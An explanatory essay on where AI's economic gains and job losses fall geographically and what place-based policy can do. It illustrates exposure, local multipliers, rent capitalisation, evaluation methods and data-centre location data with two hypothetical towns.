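# Where AI's Gains and Losses Fall, and What Place-Based Policy Can Do

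## Basic concepts: local labour markets, clusters and place-based policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human judgement, such as checking an insurance claim or writing computer code. The companies that build it are close together, in the United States mostly around San Francisco, but the workers whose tasks it can take over live in every region. Economists and governments therefore ask the same questions about AI as they did about steel mill closures and cheap imports: which parts of a country gain or lose, and whether public money should go to the places that lose or to the people who do.

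The usual worry about AI combines two claims, that the gains will gather in a few hubs and that the job losses will fall elsewhere. Oxford Economics' *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026), a consultancy briefing, presents a milder version, in which AI favours major cities with strong professional services and does less for smaller and industrial regions, while job losses stay within particular professions. Researchers at Tufts University dispute the second claim. Their forecast, Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, gives Silicon Valley the highest predicted job loss of any major US metropolitan area and ranks several university towns among the cities most at risk.

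These two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem because the claim combines three questions: where companies make AI, where people and firms use it, and where workers lose jobs to it. The answers could be different places or the same city. If the hubs that make AI also lose the most jobs to it, winners and losers would live in the same cities, and money sent to distant regions would miss most of the losers.

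Two invented towns help separate the questions of where AI is made, where it replaces workers and where its benefits go. Larkport has 200,000 jobs, a large university and several AI companies. Millden has 20,000 jobs, 6,000 of them in insurance, mostly in a claims office owned by an insurer based in another city. AI made in Larkport may replace clerks in Millden, or it may replace junior programmers in Larkport itself. If the Millden office uses AI well, the town may see little of the benefit, since the savings go first to the insurer's owners.

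### How a gain reaches a place

A place can gain through wages, profits, house values or tax revenue, and these often go to different people. For example, a data centre, a building full of computers that runs AI and other online services, uses a lot of electricity but needs few permanent staff. Industry representatives told JLARC, the audit commission of the Virginia legislature, that a typical building of 250,000 square feet may have about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors, compared with about 1,500 on site at the peak of construction. Both figures are correct, but a brief from George Mason University (2026) criticises how people use them to support opposite conclusions.

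Suppose such a data centre is built in Millden. For about a year, electricians fill the town's hotels and cafés, and then about 50 jobs remain. The county may still benefit. *New evidence on data center employment effects*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes supporters' argument that a single large campus can become one of a county's biggest taxpayers. Critics respond that the tax breaks used to attract it are costly. Any gain to Millden would therefore come mainly as money for schools and road repairs, while the profits would go to shareholders who may live on another continent. The size of the town's gain would depend on the deal that local officials negotiate. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* that the usual deal, quick and opaque, leaves little lasting benefit, and that competition for sites and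 grid connections now lets regions ask for more.

In Larkport the gain comes as high salaries, and some of it then goes into higher housing prices, which economists call capitalisation into rents. Homeowners there grow richer without doing anything, while tenants on ordinary wages grow poorer, and a rise in the town's average income can hide this. CNN's *AI is powering an economy in which many Americans are falling behind* (2026) describes a San Francisco food pantry with more than 200 people on its waiting list, a couple of miles from the offices of major AI companies whose investment and pay push up rents.

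Wages also support other local jobs. The local multiplier is the number of further local jobs that each new job supports. If ten new engineers in Larkport support the jobs of two café workers and a teacher, the multiplier is 0.3. The multiplier also applies to job losses, so if Millden's claims office closed, the town would lose more jobs than the office had.

### Drawing the boundary of a place

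To measure whether a place lost jobs, researchers must first define its boundaries. They usually use the local labour market, an area where most residents also work. If most people who live in Millden work there and few outsiders commute in, and the same is true of Larkport, then each is a separate local labour market.

The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, applies that idea by dividing the country into "travel to work areas". At least 75% of an area's working residents must work in it, and at least 75% of the people who work there must live there, though both thresholds can drop to 66.7% for larger areas. This rule gives 228 areas on 2011 census data. The ONS found 153 areas when it mapped only highly qualified workers and 416 when it mapped only those with low qualifications, because low-paid and less qualified workers tend to travel shorter distances. A claims clerk therefore tends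 to have a smaller local labour market than a software engineer on the same street.

American researchers choose among three units, which the USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* compares. Counties have good data and stable borders, but the borders are political and workers cross them daily. Metropolitan and micropolitan areas join counties around an urban core, so they leave out the most rural counties, which lack strong commuting ties to a core of at least 10,000 people. Commuting zones group counties by commuting patterns and cover the whole country, but few residents could name the zone they live in. The choice of unit can change a result. If half of the workers in Millden's data centre live across the county line, a study of counties will show a smaller gain in household income than a study of commuting zones.

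Some local labour markets contain a cluster, a group of related firms that stay close together because each becomes more productive near the others (agglomeration). An AI hub is a metropolitan area with an unusually large share of AI firms, specialists or investment, such as Larkport. Millden would not become a hub even if every office there bought AI software, because the town would still make none. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) sorts 195 US metropolitan areas into six tiers using 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption. San Francisco and San Jose are in the top tier, while 79 "Nascent Adopters" are weak in talent and research but show notable adoption. A ranking that adds these measures together is useful for planners, but it blurs the difference between making AI and using it.

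Exposure to AI is different from displacement. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks, or of a place's jobs, that AI could do or help with. If AI could help with 12 of a Millden clerk's 20 tasks, her job has an exposure of 60%. In the OECD's regional figures, which Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues reproduce in a chapter on local labour markets, a worker counts as highly exposed when generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) can do more than half of the tasks in the occupation. Those figures are based on what ChatGPT 3.5 could do. Newer systems have since overtaken it, so the figures are more useful for ranking places than for measuring what AI can do today. Displacement is the loss of a job because AI, a machine or foreign competition took over the work. If the clerk loses her job when software starts to settle claims, she is displaced, while a colleague who keeps her job and uses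 the same software to settle twice as many claims is exposed but not displaced.

One town can also have a larger share of exposed jobs than another but fewer exposed workers. If insurance is the only exposed industry and accounts for a tenth of Larkport's jobs, or 20,000, then Larkport has more than three times as many exposed workers as Millden, even though Millden's exposed share is three times as high. Which town has the bigger problem depends partly on adaptive capacity, which is how well a worker could cope with losing a job, judged by savings, age, transferable skills and nearby openings. A 58-year-old clerk in Millden has less adaptive capacity than a 30-year-old clerk in Larkport, who can walk to another employer.

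### Aid to places and aid to people

Place-based policy directs public support, such as investment, tax breaks or services, to particular areas. For example, the Appalachian Regional Commission, a US federal programme, pays for infrastructure and workforce development in a disadvantaged region, and the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added a bonus to tax credits for investment in communities with a history of fossil-fuel work. People-based policy supports individuals because of their own situation, wherever they live. Austria offers unemployed people who accept a job in another region up to €260 a month for travel and €400 for a second home. Wage insurance, which several countries have tried, tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a worse-paid job.

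Official definitions are narrower. In *Context and definition*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires three things: deliberate targeting of a place, support from a higher level of government, and a long-term aim of better economic and social outcomes there. A grant that helps Millden's clerks move to Larkport does not qualify, nor do the routine transfers that even out the budgets of rich and poor councils. The OECD also reviewed thirteen academic definitions and found that five cover only lagging places or places with unused potential, while eight cover places of any kind. This difference affects which AI policies count as place-based. Canada concentrates public AI money on research hubs in cities such as Montréal and Toronto, a strategy that Barreto and colleagues list as place-based. It certainly is under the wider definition, and it could widen the gap between Canadian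 regions.

The contrast between aid to places and aid to people dates from 1966, when the American writer Louis Winnick set "place prosperity" against "people prosperity". He was thinking of Washington, where legislators traded votes for local projects. As McCann (2023) recounts in *How Have Place-Based Policies Evolved to Date*, Winnick held that money for a depressed area mostly moves jobs around without adding to them, which economists now call spatial substitution. For example, a subsidy might bring an insurer's office to one town while the same office closes in another. He added that much of the money goes to local interests that don't need help, and that aid tied to a declining place discourages people from leaving for a better one.

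McCann replies that Winnick asserted these points without serious evidence, and calls the whole dichotomy "almost entirely illusory". The OECD's *The case for place-based policies* describes the debate as increasingly artificial and favours the term "people-in-places". The reasoning is roughly that policies to help people move also depend on places, since they work only if the destination has homes, childcare and schools, and if the movers can manage without the relatives and friends they leave behind. Policies for places work through the people in them, by training them or by drawing in firms that hire them. Even a uniform national policy has different effects in different places. A hiring subsidy, for example, does more where many people are out of work than where employers already compete for staff.

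Real programmes combine targeting by place with targeting by person. Suppose the government opens a training centre for displaced clerks in Millden because the town lost jobs, and admits each student because she lost hers. If no employer in Millden is hiring, the value of her certificate depends on whether she can afford a flat in Larkport, where there are jobs.

Still, calling the distinction illusory goes too far, because in every such example the two kinds of policy differ in what happens to the money when somebody moves. If the clerk moves to Larkport, she keeps her wage insurance, but a new road in Millden benefits her former neighbours, her former landlord and whoever moves in after her. Two programmes with the same budget can therefore help quite different people.

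### What each kind of study can show

A count records what exists in each place at a given time. If employers advertise 800 AI jobs in Larkport and 8 in Millden, Larkport has a hundred times as many advertisements, but because it also has ten times as many jobs overall, it has only ten times as many advertisements per job. Both figures are accurate, though neither shows why the gap exists or whether the advertisements made anyone in either town better off. Both also depend on which jobs are counted as "AI jobs".

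Forecasts of AI's local effects combine assumptions about what AI can do with data on the work people in each town do now. The simplest forecasts estimate only exposure, meaning how much of that work AI could do. Others also assume how quickly firms will adopt AI and what fraction of exposed jobs they will cut, which gives a number of lost jobs for a town such as Millden. Two forecasters using the same employment records can disagree widely because their results depend heavily on their assumptions, which nobody can check until firms have cut the jobs or kept them.

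A shift-share study looks at what has already happened. It combines national or global changes in each industry (the shifts) with each place's earlier mix of industries (the shares):

exposure of a town = sum over industries of (the industry's earlier share of the town's jobs × the national change in that industry)

Suppose AI use rose by 20 percentage points in insurance and by 5 points in every other industry. Insurance had 30% of Millden's jobs, so Millden's exposure is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points. Larkport had 10% of its jobs in insurance, so its exposure is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 points. The researcher then tests, across hundreds of real areas, whether employment grew more slowly where exposure was higher. Economic Policy's *AI adoption and jobs* summarises a study that compares US commuting zones in a similar way, and *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez,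 Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses a shift-share design to study data centres.

The method is useful because a town's measured exposure does not depend on its own decisions to adopt AI. If Millden's insurer had bought AI because business was already bad, a direct comparison of adopters and non-adopters would wrongly attribute the bad business to AI. Applying a national shift to an old industry mix avoids this error. However, insurance towns may have been losing work to cheaper countries over the same years, and researchers cannot separate the two causes unless they also measure the second. The method estimates only relative effects. If each extra point of exposure goes with a fall of half a point in the employment rate, Millden, which is three points more exposed than Larkport, lost 1.5 points relative to Larkport. The estimate leaves out any effect that hit both towns equally, so a total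 for the country requires a further assumption about what would have happened without AI.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in treated places with the change in similar untreated places. If employment in Millden grows by 6% in the three years after it gets its data centre, while Larkport's grows by 4%, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. This assumes that both towns would have grown at the same pace without the data centre, which is not credible when one is an insurance town and the other an AI hub. Careful researchers look for untreated towns that resemble Millden and check that the two groups had similar employment trends in the years before. They also have to consider whether the data centre hired workers, such as electricians, away from a neighbouring comparison town, because that town's loss would inflate Millden's apparent gain.

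A programme evaluation estimates what a particular policy changed, often using one of these designs. Job subsidies are usually summarised by cost per job, the public money spent divided by the jobs that would not have existed without it. Suppose Millden gains 400 jobs after a $20 million subsidy, and the ministry announces a cost of $50,000 per job. An evaluator finds that 200 of the jobs would have come anyway, so the cost is $100,000 per job. If 80 of the remaining 200 moved from Larkport, the country gained only 120 jobs, at about $167,000 each. Millden's mayor can reasonably quote $100,000, but a finance minister should use $167,000 because it accounts for the jobs Larkport lost.

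Good evaluations of local development policies are scarce. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth, a British research body, reviewed nearly 15,000, and according to figures reproduced by the OECD, only about 360 had methods robust enough to support a claim of cause and effect. Among these, a finding of "no effect" often means that the data were too weak to detect one.

What an evaluation measures matters as much as its method. If 600 clerks in Millden lose their jobs to AI and a subsidised firm then hires 600 people, mostly school-leavers and newcomers, counting jobs in the town will show a full recovery, while tracking the clerks may show that half of them are still out of work. Barreto and colleagues describe this difference between outcomes for places and for people in regions that faced a surge of cheap imports.

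## Economic theory: why industries cluster and when to aid places

Software sells at the same price wherever a company writes it, yet many AI companies pay San Francisco rents and salaries when they could cut both by moving to a town like Millden. In 1988 the economist Robert Lucas reasoned that it was hard to see why firms would accept such costs unless their neighbours made them more productive. Kline and Moretti (2013) repeat this inference in *People, Places and Public Policy*, a review of local development policy.

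### Why firms gather and what drives them apart

Economists trace this gain to sharing, matching and learning. Firms that are close together can share suppliers that none could support alone, such as a lawyer who handles only software patents. In a large labour market, an employer with an unusual vacancy and a worker with an unusual skill are more likely to find each other. Knowledge also spreads between people who meet. Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that the skills of a trade were "in the air" of an industrial district, where children picked them up without noticing. But growth raises rents, crowds the roads and pollutes the air, and these drawbacks eventually outweigh the gains from another firm or worker arriving.

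AI laboratories probably benefit most from matching and learning. A researcher who leaves one San Francisco company can join another without moving, and brings knowledge of which experiments failed. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) presents a model in which researchers choose between two regions with identical natural advantages. Either region can become the hub where all of them end up, and they stay as long as none would do better by leaving.

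Data centres share power lines and fibre-optic cables, but they employ few technicians, who have little to learn from those at neighbouring centres. A county can therefore have many data centres without becoming a hub. Its residents may still pay for congestion, since Alvarez and colleagues found that data centres raised house prices and, later, electricity prices.

Firms that only use AI can buy it over the internet from anywhere, but those in expensive cities save more by replacing workers with it because labour costs more there. Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro tested this idea on earlier office technology, using data on more than 200,000 US workplaces. According to the American Economic Association's *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026), they found that firms in expensive cities spent more on information technology per worker, and that jobs such as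 bookkeeping and data entry declined faster there. When technology became 10% cheaper relative to labour, firms used about 25% more of it per routine office worker but only about 9% more per scientist or engineer. They attribute about 30% of the faster decline in expensive cities to the fall in technology prices after 1990. Hedtrich expects the same pattern from AI, in which case routine office work would shrink faster in Larkport than in Millden.

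Remote work weakens this clustering. *Spatial Implications of Telecommuting* simulates 4,502 US locations in which working from home becomes permanently more attractive and productive. In the simulation, talent and spending power partly spread back out. Workers who can do their jobs from home end up better off, and other workers end up worse off.

### Wages, rents and the decision to move

Rents limit a hub's growth and also determine who benefits from it. The standard model comes from Sherwin Rosen (1979) and Jennifer Roback (1982). *The Economics of Place-Making Policies* (Glaeser and Gottlieb, 2008) sets it out as three conditions. Firms hire until the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Builders build until the price of a house equals the cost of supplying it, including land. People move until nobody could do better elsewhere with the same skills. High wages therefore go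 with high rents, and a town with low wages and high rents must offer amenities such as sunshine or good schools.

Suppose AI raises wages in Larkport by 9%. A tenant there takes home $3,000 a month and spends a third of it, $1,000, on rent, so her raise is worth $270. While Larkport offers a better deal than other towns, people keep arriving and rents keep rising. They stop at $1,270, a rise of 27%, because the tenant then has exactly as much left over as before the raise. If amenities stay the same, the rule is:

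rent rise that cancels a wage gain = wage gain ÷ housing's share of spending

Glaeser and Gottlieb checked this against US metropolitan areas. Incomes were about 3.3% higher where house prices were 10% higher, close to what the rule predicts if households spend a third of their budget on housing. The match supports the model but does not prove it, since better-educated people earn more and also buy better houses.

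In the example, the tenant's landlord collects the whole $270. Her neighbour who owns his home keeps his raise, and his house gains value. A Larkport nurse whose pay has not changed is $270 a month worse off.

The result depends on people being willing to move. In Millden, the same model implies that a 9% fall in wages would make enough workers leave for rents to fall by 27%, so tenants would be no worse off and landowners would bear the loss. If the clerks stay because their parents live nearby, their homes remain occupied, rents hardly fall, and the clerks bear the loss. Americans now move less than the model assumes. *Jobs for the Heartland* (Austin, Glaeser and Summers, 2018) reports that at most 3.9% a year changed county after 2008, compared with at least 6% between 1950 and 1992.

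Kline and Moretti work out the cases in between. Suppose the government subsidises wages in Millden and pays for it with a tax on everyone. Before that tax,

share of the wage rise that Millden's workers keep = (s + L) ÷ (s + L + M)

where s measures how attached workers are to their towns, and L and M measure how steeply rents rise in Larkport and Millden as people arrive. If L and M are both 1 and workers have no attachment to either town (s = 0), Millden's workers keep half of the rise. Larkport's workers gain just as much, because the people who left have lowered rents there. If s is 8, Millden's workers keep nine-tenths. They keep everything if builders can add homes in Millden at constant cost (M = 0).

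This model assumes full employment, so any job the subsidy adds in Millden must come from Larkport. Workers who move to collect the subsidy cost taxpayers more than they gain themselves. Kline and Moretti therefore conclude that the most efficient wage subsidy attracts nobody and creates no jobs in the aided town, a result they call somewhat ironic.

### Why the local multiplier is hard to add up

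The local multiplier depends on how much money stays in town. If residents spend half of their income on local services, and 80 cents of each dollar that local firms receive goes to residents as wages and profits, then 40 cents of every new dollar of income returns as local income. Another 16 cents returns in the next round, and so on, for a total of $1.67 including the original dollar. If local firms start paying more of their revenue to a distant AI supplier, and only 60 cents of each dollar goes to residents, the total falls to $1.43.

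Estimates of the local multiplier can be much larger. Spencer (2025), in *Delivering successful place-based industrial policy*, cites a study of a California tax credit in which each subsidised job brought nearly three additional workers to the local area. A national government cannot simply add up such figures, because if those workers left jobs in another town, that town's own multiplier reduces employment there further.

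### The efficiency case against aid to places

Glaeser and Gottlieb use the Rosen-Roback model to argue against sending aid to poor places. If low rents already make up for low wages, people in poor towns are no worse off than similar workers elsewhere, and aid mostly raises the value of local property. Aid also draws workers to places where they produce less. In the mid-2000s, output per person was about $16,000 in Brownsville, Texas, and about $74,000 in Bridgeport, Connecticut. Glaeser and Gottlieb would rather help people move from Brownsville to Bridgeport than try to turn Brownsville into a financial centre. The main obstacle, in their view, is that productive areas restrict building. For AI, this argument supports building more homes around San Francisco over subsidising laboratories elsewhere.

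The gains from clustering need not weaken this argument, because firms that move to Millden make their new neighbours more productive but their old neighbours less so. Suppose that a 10% larger workforce makes everyone in a town 1% more productive, that output per worker is $100,000 in both towns, and that a subsidy moves 1,000 workers from Larkport to Millden. Millden's workforce grows by 5%, so its productivity rises by 0.5%, which is worth $10 million a year on an output of $2 billion. Larkport's workforce shrinks by 0.5% and its productivity falls by only 0.05%, but its output is $20 billion, so it also loses $10 million a year.

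Kline and Moretti estimated that US manufacturing between 1970 and 2000 came close to this case, in which moving activity between places yields no national gain from clustering, though they add that other industries may differ. Glaeser and Gottlieb found some signs that an extra educated worker raises productivity more where many educated people already live. If this is true of AI research, spreading laboratories around the country would lower national output.

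### When aid can raise national output

Kline and Moretti list five kinds of market failure that could justify aid to places even if the only aim is efficiency. The simplest involves public goods. Private firms build too few roads because they cannot charge everyone who benefits, so a government can raise national welfare by building a road that is worth more to residents than it costs. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which brought electricity and roads to a poor region of the US from 1933, is the standard example.

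Agglomeration can justify aid if a town could settle into more than one lasting state. Perhaps no software firm would move to Millden on its own, but 50 would stay if they all came. A large temporary subsidy, or "big push", could then have a permanent effect. It is hard to know which towns are in this position. After the atomic bombings, the populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned fairly quickly to their earlier trends, which suggests that even huge shocks may not change a place permanently. Other studies have found lasting changes.

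Costly hiring is another reason to aid particular places. When recruiting is expensive, firms advertise too few jobs, especially where workers are least productive. Kline and Moretti show that the best hiring subsidy is therefore larger in less productive towns, even if workers can move freely.

Gaps in insurance and credit markets hurt people in declining towns. A Millden homeowner who works for the insurer could lose her job and much of the value of her house in the same year, and she can buy little protection against either loss. Aid that rises when a town is in trouble works as insurance. A clerk without savings may also be unable to borrow enough to move, though moving vouchers, which aid people rather than places, would solve that problem more directly.

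Existing policies can also distort where people work. The US federal income tax ignores local living costs, so a worker in an expensive city pays more tax than one with the same purchasing power in a cheap town. Kline and Moretti cite an estimate that this reduces employment in high-wage areas by about 13% in the long run. Correcting this distortion would mean subsidising richer areas, whereas most place-based policy subsidises poorer ones.

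When counties finance the aid themselves, competition between them can shift the benefit to the company. If several identical counties want the same data centre, each raises its offer until winning is worth no more than losing, and the company ends up with the whole local gain. A county keeps some of the gain only if the project is worth more there than in the next-best county.

### Joblessness as a reason to aid places

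Glaeser later made an exception to his own argument. With Benjamin Austin and Lawrence Summers, he pointed out that poor US regions had stopped catching up with rich ones and that joblessness had become a lasting local problem, which a model that assumes full employment cannot explain. In 2016, more than 35% of men aged 25 to 54 were out of work in Flint, Michigan, compared with 5% in Alexandria, Virginia.

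Austin and colleagues' main claim is that an increase in demand for labour raises employment more where more people are out of work. They tested this with shocks from national changes in industries, Chinese imports and military spending. In all three cases, employment responded more in places with a history of high joblessness, though the difference was not statistically significant for military spending. They call the results "far from definitive".

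Suppose $1 million in wage subsidies creates 20 jobs in a place with high joblessness and 10 in a place with low joblessness. Austin and colleagues estimate that when a low-paid worker is jobless, taxpayers, friends and family bear costs of 21% to 36% of a typical low wage, or $5,250 to $9,000 per job at a wage of $25,000 a year. The subsidy therefore saves them $105,000 to $180,000 where joblessness is high and half as much where it is low. Moving the money from the low-joblessness place to the high-joblessness one would also add ten jobs nationally.

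This argument supports adjusting national programmes to local conditions and does not require big projects. For example, Austin and colleagues suggest that tenants with housing vouchers could lose 20 cents of benefit instead of 30 for each extra dollar they earn in areas where employment responds strongly. They see little reason to subsidise jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, where housing limits growth. If they are right, displaced clerks in Millden may justify a larger job subsidy than displaced programmers in Larkport, even if Larkport loses more jobs.

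### A flat payment compared with a means-tested one

Aid to places might also redistribute income, but where people live is a poor guide to their income. Austin and colleagues calculate that the state people live in explains only 1.1% of the variation in their incomes.

Millden and Larkport are hypothetical towns with 1,000 households each. In Millden, 600 households earn $20,000 and 400 earn $60,000. In Larkport, 200 earn $20,000 and 800 earn $60,000. The government has $2.4 million to distribute. It can pay every Millden household the same amount, or pay the poorer households in both towns and reduce each payment by 20 cents for every dollar the household earns above $20,000.

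| | Flat payment in Millden | Means-tested payment in both towns |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $2,400 to 1,000 households | $3,000 to 800 households |
| Share of money that reaches poorer households | 60% | 100% |
| Poorer households that get nothing | 200 | 0 |
| What a poorer household keeps of an extra $10,000 in pay, after 30% tax | $7,000 | $5,000 |

The means-tested payment is better targeted, but it reduces the reward for extra work. The flat payment does not, but it gives $960,000 to better-off households and also attracts movers. If someone who was nearly indifferent between the towns moves to Millden for the $2,400 and earns $10,000 less there, the government pays the grant and loses $3,000 in tax.

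Gaubert, Kline and colleagues (2021) asked in *Place-Based Redistribution* whether a country that already has a well-designed income tax should pay residents of poor places extra. Their answer depends on why poorer people live there. If better-paid people simply prefer other places, where people live gives information about their earning power that their income does not, and a small payment helps. Movers then earn the same as before, so the government loses no income tax. If the poor live there only because it is cheap, and everyone has the same tastes, an extra payment achieves nothing that the income tax could not. If skilled workers are especially productive elsewhere, as engineers would be in Larkport, the best payment favours the poor place when few people would move in response, and the richer one when many would.

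Gaubert and colleagues then applied their model to poor areas that the US government had already targeted for aid. In their model, the best policy gave residents an average advantage of $3,143 in poor urban neighbourhoods and $4,329 in poor rural counties. Most of the rural advantage came from letting residents keep more of each extra dollar they earned, and only $532 came from a larger grant to people with no earnings. When the researchers assumed that people were twice as ready to move, the urban advantage became slightly negative and the rural advantage fell to $573.

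### Models of AI across regions

Two recent models apply this kind of theory to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regional Disparities*, Casas, Christou and colleagues simulate the spread of AI across the regions of the European Union, dividing each region's workers by their exposure to it. In their preliminary results, AI widens regional gaps, with labour markets improving in more developed regions and getting worse, or barely changing, in less developed ones.

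Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, study a single region that buys AI from a supplier elsewhere. Its law offices and design studios all already use AI. Each firm chooses between keeping a full team of specialists, which brings higher profits per sale, and using AI for part of the team's work, which saves on salaries. Those salaries pay for much of what other local firms sell.

Suppose a firm with a full team pays $400,000 in salaries and keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees. An automated firm pays $200,000 in salaries and keeps 70 cents. If every firm keeps its team, local spending is high and each firm sells $1.2 million, for a profit of $680,000. A firm that automated alone would make only $640,000, so no firm automates. If every firm automates, local spending falls and each sells only $800,000, for a profit of $360,000. A firm that rebuilt its team alone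 would make $320,000, so no firm rebuilds. Both situations last, although every firm earns more when all of them keep their teams.

Banerjee and Wang propose charging automated firms and giving the money directly to firms with full teams, at no cost to taxpayers. The charge would end once all the teams were back. But they find that if too few teams remain, rebuilding costs more than it is worth, and the best policy is to let automation continue.

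The result depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that residents pay the same for a given quality of service whether or not firms automate. If automation lowered prices, residents would have more to spend elsewhere in town and the trap would be weaker. The second is that displaced workers don't quickly replace their lost earnings in the same region. The third is that the supplier is based elsewhere, so its fees leave the local economy, as they would in Millden. In a city like San Francisco, some of that money would return as salaries for the supplier's staff.

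## Counts of where AI is built and used

If the theory of clustering is right, companies will build AI in a few places while firms almost anywhere use it over the internet. Counts of job advertisements and users broadly fit this pattern in the United States. However, companies put data centres where they can get electricity, often far from the AI companies, and San Francisco is only average among large US cities in the share of its businesses that use AI.

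### Where companies build AI

The most detailed US count is the Brookings map of July 2025, with six tiers and 14 measures. *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report*, from Dallas Innovates, gives most of the values for Dallas-Fort Worth, which ranked 13th. For talent, Brookings counted 2,093 doctoral students in related programmes and 7,838 workers who list AI skills in online profiles. For innovation, it counted 49 papers at top conferences, 816 AI patents, five federal research contracts and 9.9 million credits for time on high-performance computers. For adoption, it counted 22,043 advertisements for jobs that need AI skills, 344 AI start-ups and 137 venture capital deals. It also estimated that 36% of local jobs are exposed to generative AI, 31% of firms keep files in digital form and 26% use cloud computing.

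The adoption group includes measures of things other than adoption. Start-ups and venture capital deals are signs that a region makes AI, whether or not its other firms use it. Greater exposure raises a region's ranking, presumably because exposed firms have more use for AI, but forecasters use similar figures to find places where AI could destroy jobs. A region with many exposed office jobs can therefore rank higher even though those jobs may be at risk.

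| Brookings tier | Metropolitan areas | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 | Far ahead in talent, innovation and adoption |
| Star Hubs | 28 | Strong in all three |
| Emerging Centers | 14 | Among the best in two, still developing the other |
| Focused Movers | 29 | Excellent in one, with a base in the others |
| Nascent Adopters | 79 | Moderate overall, with adoption ahead of the rest |
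| Others | 43 | Behind in several |

About two-thirds of advertised AI jobs are in the 30 areas in the top two tiers, and 13% are in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven* reports two-thirds of the national total, but Dallas Innovates reports 67% of the total for the areas studied, so the national share may be slightly lower. Some of this concentration reflects only the size of the cities.

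Brookings does not seem to have published a newer edition. In August 2026, the Greater Madison Chamber of Commerce in Wisconsin was still measuring its region against the 2025 map. The chamber's own surveys show how quickly the adoption figures go out of date. Nearly half of the employers surveyed in 2024 were not using AI at all, while roughly 80% of those surveyed a year later were using it intentionally.

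It is harder to tell whether the building of AI has spread. The previous Brookings map, from 2021, used seven measures and covered 384 areas. Brookings' *Five charts that reveal the geography of the AI economy* puts the 2021 share of AI activity in San Francisco, San Jose and 13 "early adopter" areas at over half, while *Building AI cities* (Muro, Jacobs and Liu, 2023) puts it at about two-thirds. The two-thirds share of these 15 areas in 2021 isn't directly comparable with the two-thirds share of 30 areas in 2025, because the 2021 figure covers papers, patents and companies as well as job advertisements, and research clusters more tightly than hiring does. San Francisco and San Jose had about a quarter of AI conference papers, patents and companies in 2021, roughly double their later share of advertisements.

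Shares of AI jobs by state are older data but give a cleaner comparison over time. According to *AI careers spread across the US, outgrowing traditional tech hubs*, Texas went from 6% of US AI jobs in 2018 to over 8% in 2023, Florida from 2% to 4%, and 12 Midwestern states together from 10% to 13%. New York and New Jersey fell from about 12% to 11%. AI jobs remained a much smaller part of all jobs in the states that gained. Generative AI was new in 2023, and its jobs were again concentrated at first. Muro and colleagues found that six metropolitan areas, including Boston and Seattle, had 47% of generative AI job ads over the ten months to May 2023.

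### Which jobs leave the places that start first

AI jobs overall can spread while the best ones stay where they are. Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues followed jobs in 29 disruptive technologies of the previous 20 years, including AI and machine learning. Muro and colleagues report that the lower-skilled jobs gradually spread to other areas while the most valuable work stayed in the places that pioneered each technology. Brookings reports from the same research that a new technology can take around 50 years to spread fully, and that even then the pioneering places keep the highest-skilled jobs for decades.

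The 50 years must be partly a projection, since most of the technologies are newer than that. The difference between kinds of job matters more for regional policy. If AI follows the pattern, Millden's insurer may eventually hire someone to maintain its claims software, while Larkport will keep the researchers who designed the model behind it. A count of AI jobs would include both, so Millden would appear to be catching up. The Bay Area could therefore keep a lasting lead despite the gains in Texas and the Midwest.

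AI could turn out to be an exception. Muro and colleagues considered whether open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, might spread the industry more widely. They expected that the most advanced research would probably remain in a few centres, but they based this on a few months of advertisements in early 2023.

### Where the data centres are

Most AI runs in data centres, which are distributed differently from AI jobs. In a 2026 study in *Nature Cities*, Camilla Ancona, Maurizio Porfiri and colleagues located 4,283 data centres in the contiguous United States. *Inside the Urban Machine*, published by the researchers' engineering school, NYU Tandon, reports that 97.5% of them are inside metropolitan or micropolitan areas. The rest are on average 8.5 miles from the nearest urban edge.

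The Washington area has 610 of the country's data centres, or 14.2%, followed by Chicago with 241. San Jose is eighth with 130, behind Columbus, Ohio. San Francisco is not in the top ten, so it has at most 76, the number in tenth-placed Des Moines. The two Bay Area metropolitan areas therefore have less than 5% of the country's data centres between them, but 13% of its AI job advertisements. Boston and Seattle are also outside the top ten.

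The best predictor of where companies build data centres was local electricity generating capacity. Closed coal plants attract developers because their power lines and grid connections are still there. Data centres under development were twice as likely to be in cities that overlap with "energy communities" as in other cities. Energy communities are former fossil-fuel areas where the Inflation Reduction Act adds a bonus to clean-energy tax credits. Data centres also cluster where there are many IT workers and fast internet connections. Water shortages seemed to matter less, even though data centres use large amounts of water for cooling.

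Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) counts over 3,000 operating data centres and over 1,500 in development. Of the operating ones, 87% are in urban areas, but 67% of the planned ones are in rural areas. This difference partly explains why many of the disputes about data centres are in the countryside.

*The Data Center Treasure Hunt*, the *Nature Cities* team's account on Springer Nature Communities, shows that both groups of researchers took their data from the same commercial database, so the rest of the explanation lies in their definitions. Metropolitan areas consist of whole counties, including farmland, whereas the Census Bureau's urban areas, which Pew used, cover only densely settled land. A campus in a field 40 miles from Washington can be metropolitan in one study and rural in the other. Local officials who ask whether "rural"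 places are getting data centres can therefore get different answers depending on the definition used.

These counts also include many buildings that run ordinary websites and company databases, and they treat a small server hall in New York the same as a campus with a hundred times its computing power. If AI companies concentrate their largest machines at the new rural sites, AI computing is already further from San Francisco than the building counts suggest.

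### Where people and firms use AI

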